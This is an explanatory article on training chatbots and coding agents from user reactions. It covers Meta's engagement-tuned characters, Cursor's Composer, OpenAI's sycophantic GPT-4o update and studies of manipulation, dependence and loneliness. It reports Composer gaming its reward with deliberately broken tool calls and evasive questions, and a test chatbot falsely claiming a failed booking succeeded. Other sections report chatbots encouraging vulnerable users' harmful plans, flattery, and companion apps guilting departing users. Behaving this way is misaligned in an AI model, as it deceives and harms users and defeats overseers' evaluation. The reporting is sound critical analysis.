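Meta's team judged each version by its effect on engagement breadth (the average share of days active) and depth (the average use per active person, such as messages sent). In a seven-day test of 100 people, for example, 60 might never open the product, while the other 40 each use it on two days and send 50 messages over the week. Breadth would be 80 active days out of a possible 700, or 11.4%, and depth would be 50 messages. The largest increase in breadth in Meta's tests, 8.8%, would add about seven active days to that total. The largest increase in depth, 19.4%, would add about ten messages per active person.

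The engineers trained models to predict five reactions: a reply within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and a written comment. They kept only the predictions of replies and thumbs-up ratings, and used them only to help choose training examples. The main reward in reinforcement learning came from annotators' judgments.

Nie and colleagues give several reasons for this. Users often rate the final answer but not a clarifying question, so a reward model trained on thumbs ratings favors long answers over useful questions. People also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. The team compares the result to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT, and it closely resembles the goodbyes produced by training on hearts. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varies by activity, so a reward model can predict ratings fairly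 well by recognizing a romantic role-play or a request for an image, without judging the quality of the reply. Users who were happy earlier in a conversation are also more likely to react well to the latest message, whatever it contains.

The table compares each public version with the one before it. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which a reward model scored the new version's reply to a real user higher than the old version's. An asterisk marks a change small enough that chance could explain it.

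| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.38%* | +3.5%* | 52.2% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 53.6% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
| V12 | +0.05%* | −2.9% | 70.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% |
| V15 | +0.41%* | +5.0% | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions, all but V12, improved both measures. Their detailed results are a little weaker. V8 did slightly worse on breadth, and only V10, V11, V13 and V14 show gains on both measures that are hard to explain by chance. Some of the improvement came from new features. V9 introduced images on request, which alone raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, and V10 began sending images without being asked. Still, two gains of almost 20% in depth within a few months are large.

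V12 scored highest with the reward model but did worst with users. There had been a warning before its release, when a second reward model, which the team had trained on conversations with staff and contractors, preferred V12 to its predecessor in only 43.7% of comparisons. The team concluded that V12 had fitted one set of training data too closely. It decided to keep the preference rate on user conversations below 65%, and ideally near 60%, and to treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning.

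Comparing the reward models looks more useful than the 65% limit. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 followed the new rules, but V14 exceeded the limit, at 68.1%, and had the largest gain in breadth. V11 had also exceeded it and succeeded. The two reward models differed by 27 points for V12, the one failed release, but by only 11 for V14 and 3 for V11, so the gap between them distinguishes the failure from the successes much better than the limit does. With only one failure, either rule could turn out to be wrong.

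Another experiment showed that fixing the reward isn't always enough. The engineers removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could no longer affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The language model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations it trained on, so the engineers had to clean those conversations as well.

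During training for engagement, the characters got better at following instructions from the people who created them. The rate of violations fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8, partly because annotators marked these violations and rewrote the replies. But the characters' technical skills declined. V7, the last version before the public launch, solved 50.5% of the problems on a standard math test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model that Meta started from.

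Meta also uses automated classifiers as a safety check, to screen new characters, users' messages and the model's replies and reject unsafe ones. A new version has to pass automated tests and a review by red-teamers, people who try to provoke harmful behavior, before Meta releases it. The published results give little evidence of how well these checks worked. False refusals on user conversations fell from 48.8% in V9 to 20.4% in V15, but Meta does not give a rate of safety violations for each version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the characters also produced more harmful replies.

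### A new version of Composer every five hours

Meta's team trained two copies of a model, one on conversations with the latest version and one on older conversations. In an A/B test, the first copy had 10.6% greater depth than the second. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, takes the use of fresh data much further. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and later renamed the product Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

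Cursor began with Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

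The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A company that rewarded accepted suggestions without penalizing rejected ones would train the model to interrupt constantly. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer to dismiss. If they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79.

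Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and changes code across a project. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for serious regressions. If the updated model passes, Cursor releases it to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

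In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Users also waited 10.3% less time for a response. Cursor has not published the number of users or the margins of error. These measures probably overlap with the reward, so the gains are weaker evidence of better code than gains on an independent measure would be.

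Real-time training is only one part of how Composer is trained. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the model's main reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions. The team adds rewards and penalties when it sees odd habits, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or writing to-do lists and then abandoning them. In December 2026, Cursor's product page, *Composer*, still listed training on real users' interactions among the company's methods.

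### Broken tool calls and evasive questions

Gaps in how Cursor scored Composer's work led to two reward hacks. Composer reads files and runs commands by sending instructions called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Simple arithmetic is enough to explain the broken calls, which Jackson and colleagues describe as deliberate. If success earned 1 point and failure lost 1, a task with a 20% chance of success would have an expected reward of −0.6. Examples with broken calls were discarded, so they received no penalty. Each failed attempt made ordinary tool calls less likely on that kind of task, so the share of broken calls could grow. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as failures.

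The other hack was harder to recognize because asking a clarifying question is often good behavior, as when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so a risky edit could lower its score but a question could not. Composer began asking questions instead of attempting difficult edits. Nothing in the reward limited how often it asked, and without a correction the share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

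Tab's reward has the same feature, since showing nothing earns zero. This works well for Tab because a programmer who gets no suggestion keeps typing. An unnecessary question from an agent asked to fix a bug wastes the programmer's time, but Composer's reward did not count that lost time. Meta's thumbs-up models had the opposite bias and scored clarifying questions too low. In both cases, how readily the model asked questions depended on what the company happened to count.

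Jackson and colleagues argue that real-time training makes hacks more likely but also easier to expose. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but people who are trying to finish their work will notice when something goes wrong, so each hack "essentially becomes a bug report." In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, gives another reason to distrust simulations. He says models can sometimes tell that an environment is fake and try tricks there to get a better reward.

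The argument is fairly convincing for coding. Programmers can run the code, they usually respond within an hour, and many will delete an edit that doesn't work. But Cursor's own example of the clarifying questions weakens the argument a little, because the engineers found that problem by watching the edit rate, while the reward from users' reactions had encouraged the behavior or at least had not penalized it. Users may also stay satisfied for months with code that has some defects, such as a security hole.

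Cursor's engineers also write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", raising it must lead to a better model. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show that any particular reward captures what users want. A person who asks a chatbot for comfort or medical advice can't check the response the way a programmer can by running code, so the argument is much less reassuring about training on reactions to those conversations.

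### When only a few users are easy to manipulate

The hacks in the production systems were all fairly mild, such as needless goodbyes and avoidable questions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how much worse the problem could get. One language model played the users and rated the answers, and the researchers trained another, the small Llama 3 8B, on the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. They repeated this over several rounds, much as a company might keep retraining a chatbot on its latest thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

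The chatbot had gone through safety training and at first behaved well in most situations, but within a few rounds it learned harmful strategies. In one setting it tried to book a flight for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the failure tended to get a poor rating, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In conversations modeled on therapy, some simulated users wanted support for drug use or violence and gave high ratings when they got it, so the chatbot learned to encourage them.

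Most real people would not reward such answers. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the simulated therapy users easy to influence, with background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

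Two common remedies the researchers tried worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations before training helped more, but it sometimes led the chatbot to manipulate users in subtler ways. The manipulative models often scored about as well as the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

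These results may not predict what happens with real users, because the researchers designed the simulated users' weaknesses and the descriptions of the vulnerable users gave the chatbot unusually clear clues. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated ratings don't represent real users in every setting, and that one setting, in which users had good experiences after taking harmful advice, is unrealistic. The experiments do show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation without anyone intending it, even when only a small share of users is susceptible.

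Meta's later work with real people found nothing so extreme. A much larger model, whose reward included helpfulness and safety, became bubbly and said goodbye too often. But Meta's tests were not designed to find harm concentrated in a small group. If an update badly affects 2% of users and does not affect anyone else, the average across all users moves by only a fiftieth of the effect. If the affected users like the answers, that average moves in the direction the company wants. Han and colleagues broke down their results by type of conversation and found the largest increases in hearts in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where one might expect more users to depend on the chatbot. Meta would have had to examine those users' conversations separately to learn whether they fared worse, and neither of its papers reports such a comparison.

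## Why did OpenAI release a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o to everyone on ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users, whereas Meta tested its assistants trained on heart reactions on a sample of users. The GPT-4o update was trained partly on thumbs-up ratings. It praised almost anything people showed it, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the release.

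OpenAI published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days and a detailed post-mortem on May 2. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal later added details from employees, many of them unnamed. These accounts agree on most events but differ on how clearly staff had warned about flattery before the launch.

### A year of training on preferences

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024 and topped LM Arena with record scores. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report that the model owed much of its popularity to a method staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization" (*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Wall Street Journal, reprinted in Low, 2025). Millions of times a day, OpenAI showed ChatGPT users two answers and asked which they preferred. It turned those choices into a training signal.

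People who worked on the model told the reporters that early versions with a lot of this training were not much better at science or reasoning in internal tests. But one that OpenAI put on LM Arena anonymously did far better than expected. The training also increased the number of daily users, by what one of these people called a "'wow' bump". Staff could see GPT-4o's contribution to that number on internal dashboards and heard about it in company meetings and on Slack.

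Some employees warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. People involved in the training said engineers kept relying on the signals in later updates because they had worked so well with users.

In its August 2024 release notes, OpenAI announced an update that users "tend to prefer" but wrote that it could not yet explain exactly how the answers differed. A company that doesn't know why users prefer an update can select for flattery without realizing it.

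In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) reports that OpenAI co-founder John Schulman has suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Someone who shares a business plan usually hopes to hear that it is good, while a paid annotator reading the same conversation has no such stake. LUPO and thumbs ratings both rely on the judgment of the person who wrote the prompt.

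### How HH won

For the April update, OpenAI's engineers changed how they used user feedback and memory, and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when they tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

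The primary signal can lose influence even if nobody reduces its weight. For example, if it has 60 of 100 points and engineers add a new signal worth 20 points, the primary signal's share falls from 60% to 50%. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

The post-mortem doesn't mention LUPO. Schechner and colleagues connect LUPO to GPT-4o and its later updates, but they don't single out the April update. LUPO probably helped shape the model the engineers started from, but its contribution to the sudden change in April is unknown.

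Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes. The engineers kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried these on some users in an A/B test. The winner was a version called HH. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI wrote that the users who tried the model seemed to like it, but did not mention rival candidates or return rates for this update.

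Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, still had to give HH a "vibe check", OpenAI's term for hands-on testing by experts. A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss this problem of sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It writes that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, partly because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. Overruling a vague feeling would be a less serious mistake than overruling a warning about sycophancy, which OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for model behavior,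 told models to avoid.

OpenAI considered holding the update back because of testers' concerns, but writes that it decided to launch "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model."

### Four days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the new version on April 24 and finished the next day. Its release notes described the model as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes." Users soon posted examples of its flattery. When one asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". When another claimed to be both a god and a prophet, it called this "incredibly powerful" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*). Georgetown Law cites a more dangerous example, in which a user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and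 ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the old and new prompts in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe did not cause the problem, although Aidan McLaughlin's remark about a system message with unintended effects had made the old prompt look like the cause. On Monday the company began restoring the previous model, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

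That model, known internally as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described its responses as "more balanced", but Altman had just written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI made GG the default again. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back any further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

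The trouble also began before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a surge of emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. HH was available for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain most of these cases.

### What each check could detect

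OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The table summarizes its account of the checks it used at the time.

| Check | What it covered | Why it did not stop HH |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | The tests of behavior were too narrow to catch sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Flattery can harm well-meaning users in ordinary conversations |
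| Frontier-risk tests and red-teaming | Severe risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and risky new products | They look for different dangers, and OpenAI doesn't run them on every update |
| Vibe checks | Whether the model seemed helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec | Testers sensed a problem but had no score to set against the good results |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Flattery can raise all three |

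None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not part of the launch process. The company was also developing sycophancy tests. Its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions that OpenAI could have used.

The training and the A/B test both used thumbs ratings, so HH was likely to do well on that measure in the test whether it had become more helpful or just more flattering.

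It is less obvious why a model that won its A/B test drew so many complaints. The journalist Kelsey Piper called it a "New Coke phenomenon", after the 1985 recipe that won taste tests but that many Coca-Cola drinkers rejected. She guessed that more flattering answers probably win a side-by-side comparison but become annoying when every answer flatters. Her explanation, which Nolan quotes, fits the preference results well but the return rate less well. People in the test were also more likely to come back to HH daily, and by then they had presumably seen more than one flattering answer.

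The people who complained may have differed from the average user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH. When the company replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, many people protested, and Altman restored the older model for paying subscribers. The A/B test may have measured what most users liked quite accurately, though what users like may not be good for them.

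### Choosing the best of five

Choosing the winner of an A/B test could have made ChatGPT more sycophantic even if OpenAI had never trained GPT-4o on thumbs ratings. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes five candidates, since the Times reported only a "handful".

Suppose all five come from the same training process, so none has an advantage beforehand, but they differ by chance in how much users like them. A standard deviation measures how widely their scores typically spread around the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of five will be 1.16 standard deviations above the average, on average. Suppose also that sycophancy has a correlation of 0.5 with the score. Then:

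winner's expected sycophancy = 0.5 × 1.16 = 0.58 standard deviations above average

The company will pick a candidate with above-average sycophancy nearly three times out of four, even though nobody has checked for sycophancy. Testing more candidates strengthens the effect, from an expected increase of 0.28 standard deviations with two candidates to 0.77 with ten. Screening the candidates for intelligence and safety first helps only if the more sycophantic ones tend to score lower on those tests.

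The increase from one choice may be too small for users to notice, especially if the candidates are similar. But OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If each winner became the starting point for the next five candidates, and the spread and correlation stayed the same, five rounds would raise sycophancy by 2.9 standard deviations. Other training signals might push it back down between rounds.

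The effects of selection and training can also add up, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much each contributed to HH's flattery. Choosing the runner-up in April might not have helped much, because the other candidates may have been trained on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Bad weights, a missing test or poor judgment?

There is good evidence that the reward weights made HH so flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined what went into HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In its first statement, OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". In its post-mortem, OpenAI was more cautious, calling its explanation an early assessment and saying that each of the changes may have contributed. Neither OpenAI account describes the most direct test, which would be to retrain HH without the thumbs reward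 and compare the two models.

According to The Decoder, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin has offered another explanation, that ChatGPT's flattery was deliberate because users are extremely sensitive to honest analysis of their personalities. That might help explain why earlier versions were agreeable, but not why the problem suddenly got much worse in late April.

The weights explain how the model became flattering, but OpenAI could have decided not to release it. A sycophancy test would probably have helped, since HH's behavior was extreme enough for users to notice almost immediately. A bad score would have given the Model Behavior team a number to weigh against the A/B results. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company should have had such tests, but asks what they would have shown. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*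 argues more broadly that because OpenAI tests for particular problems, adding one test leaves it exposed to the next problem it hasn't thought of, and recommends testing everything in the Model Spec that might fail.

There is good reason to doubt that a sycophancy test alone would have prevented the release. OpenAI kept the version called GG for its technical gains after Altman had publicly called it too sycophantic. Managers could have accepted a poor sycophancy score for the same reason, unless the company had required models to pass the test before launch.

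Managers also trusted the metrics over the testers, which Willison (2025) considers the biggest mistake. OpenAI writes in its post-mortem that vibe checks exist partly to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss, so a good A/B result was a weak reason to set the testers' concerns aside.

Lambert is more sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI looks at hundreds of signals before a release, and he points out that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down. If a company canceled a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy, it would release very little. But OpenAI could have briefly delayed the update instead of canceling it. ChatGPT already had a working model, and the delay would have given staff time to find out what was bothering the testers.

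The launch decision is the best-supported of these explanations for why HH reached the public. OpenAI calls it "the wrong call", and employees also say that metrics outweighed the vibe check. The missing test made that mistake easier to make, because managers had to weigh a feeling against many good scores.

Some people in AI believe that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and withdrew the change only because of the backlash. Lambert, who knows several of them, thinks it was a training and evaluation error. Leading staff who train models' behavior at several AI companies told him that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". This is compatible with the report that HH won partly because more users returned daily, since a company can use retention to choose among models even if the people who designed the training didn't consider it.

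Georgetown Law also points out that OpenAI had lost many safety staff over the previous year and had cut the time and resources for safety testing that April, according to the Financial Times. Those changes may have made the company less cautious, but no public evidence connects them to the decision about HH. It is also not publicly known who approved the release.

Legal cases may provide more evidence. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that eight states sued the company in October, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable to keep people using it longer. OpenAI responded by pointing to protections such as parental controls and break reminders.

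### What OpenAI promised to change

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B test looked good. That rule would have given the testers' concerns about HH much more weight.

OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, improve its A/B tests, check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec, and give hands-on testing more weight. It planned to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before release. OpenAI had done little to publicize the April changes because it expected them to be minor, and it said it would now announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

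In its first statement, OpenAI said it was changing how it used feedback in training to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would work well if Piper is right that people tire of constant flattery. If they keep enjoying it, rewarding long-term satisfaction could also encourage flattery. OpenAI also planned to offer several default personalities, which would let people avoid a flattering chatbot or choose one.

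By July 2025, OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them, according to Georgetown Law. The company later told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to stop user feedback from becoming too powerful. But Schechner and colleagues interpret the request in Altman's "code red" memo for "better use of user signals" as a call for more training on data such as one-click ratings. They report that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of that approach.

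## Do the things users like and return to serve them well?

After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Giving weight to satisfaction, long conversations or return visits helps users only if these metrics are good proxies for their interests. To test a proxy, researchers need to check whether it correlates with a separate measure of how users are doing, such as loneliness, regret or willingness to patch up a quarrel. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026.

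### People prefer the chatbot that takes their side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only those in which the community had judged the poster at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

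Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such endorsement. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly gave each person either a chatbot that endorsed their actions or one that disapproved. On seven-point scales, people with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also said they were more likely to come back with similar questions, by about 13% in the live chats.

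The experiments randomly assigned people to chatbots, so these effects are causal. But the 13% is a difference between average scores on a rating scale, not an increase in return visits, which the experiments didn't measure. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to take neutral answers as approval. The results therefore don't show how much a chatbot's ratings would drop if it asked a gentle question about the other person's side instead of disapproving.

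It is also hard to say who was harmed in the live chats, because nobody had judged those conflicts and some people who came away surer of themselves may have been right. The other two experiments avoid this problem by using dilemmas in which Reddit users had found the person at fault, and the effect on people's sense of being right was larger there. But those participants only imagined themselves in the situation.

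In one of these experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI system, although AI had written all of it. People trusted the advice less when they thought it came from AI, but it swayed them just as much. A survey question about trust would therefore be a poor measure of how strongly a chatbot influences its users.

### Thumbs-up for conversations that mislead

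Anthropic has looked for a similar pattern in ratings that real users gave its chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what it calls disempowerment, which occurs when a conversation leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they would flag a conversation in which Claude confirmed a user's delusion or wrote every message the user sent to a partner.

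They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true of all three kinds: distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions.

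The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were again above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they appeared to have acted against their own values. The method partly explains the low ratings, since the classifier often recognized such actions by expressions of regret, like "it wasn't me", and people who regret following advice seldom praise it. The contrast is still useful because someone who has sent a disastrous message to an ex-partner knows that something went wrong, while someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy thinks Claude helped them see the truth. A company can therefore use thumbs ratings to help detect actions that users regret, but the same ratings may reward a model for encouraging false beliefs.

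This evidence is all correlational. Users choose which conversations to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The classifiers are also imprecise. Their ratings were within one level of a human judge's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level can turn "mild" into "moderate".

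Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would pass these preferences on to a model. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and selected among them using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting from more candidates did not much change how disempowering the chosen answers were, so this kind of reward model seems safer than raw thumbs ratings, but it did little to correct the problem.

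### Staying longer without enjoying it

Conversation length is a flawed measure of value because a chatbot can make it hard to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each app and signed off after four exchanges. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

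The audit doesn't show what caused these replies. A company may have asked for them or trained for them by rewarding engagement, or the model may have been imitating clingy characters from fiction. Chai had publicly described training for longer conversations but had the lowest rate of the five, so such training doesn't always lead to this tactic.

To measure the effect on users, the researchers had 1,161 adults each talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave a randomly chosen reply, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read a short exchange ending with one of these replies or a plainer neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

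| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "No, you're not going", while grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing the user for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
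| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

In a randomized experiment, all five manipulative replies caused people to keep talking longer. De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as a 14-fold boost in engagement, which in absolute terms is a little over three extra messages and 82 extra seconds.

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the user said again that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. In a third experiment, the promise of "one more thing" made people more curious than a neutral farewell did, but it didn't make them expect to enjoy continuing any more.

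The "one more thing" teaser is the most worrying of these tactics for a company that relies on usage metrics. A company that tracked cancellations might notice that the clingy and threatening replies drove people away. But the teaser produced the most extra conversation, and people who read it were no more inclined to quit than those who saw a neutral farewell. In a week-long test, both session length and retention might look fine. People who saw the teaser every evening could eventually tire of it, but an experiment with one goodbye can't show that.

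Long conversations can also accompany much more serious harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot build on each other's claims until the user holds beliefs far removed from reality. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking, which the chatbot often encouraged. Some users thought they had discovered new physics, and others that they had awakened a conscious machine.

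The researchers used a language model to label each message, then compared how long conversations continued after different kinds of message. Conversations continued more than twice as long on average after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after messages without it. They also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages.

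These are correlations in a small and unusual group. Romance may have prolonged the conversations, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to bring it up. Moore and colleagues recruited people who had been harmed, so their figures can't show how often romantic conversations end badly, but the figures do show that an extremely long conversation can be a sign of trouble. A dashboard that reports only average length would count these users among the product's most engaged.

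### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by MIT and OpenAI that asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The study randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from one minute to almost 28 minutes.

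By the end of the study, people who had used ChatGPT more were lonelier, spent less time with other people, depended on it more emotionally and were more likely to use it compulsively. This held after the researchers adjusted for people's earlier scores on the same questionnaires. But participants chose how long to talk to it, so this is still a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonely, or someone who has a lonely month may turn to ChatGPT more often.

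OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports an experiment that randomized the voice. People given the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.16 minutes a day, 42% more than the 4.35 minutes for people given text, but the expressive voice did not lead to worse outcomes over the month than text or the neutral voice. A feature can therefore increase the time people spend without doing measurable harm, even if the heaviest users are worse off than everyone else. A company would misread this experiment if it treated extra minutes as harmful or beneficial in themselves.

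The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall. Average loneliness fell slightly during the month, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

Averages can also hide the people most at risk. A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analyzed more than 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. It found that a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab warn that effects on this group may not be noticeable in platform-wide averages.

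### The case for trusting users

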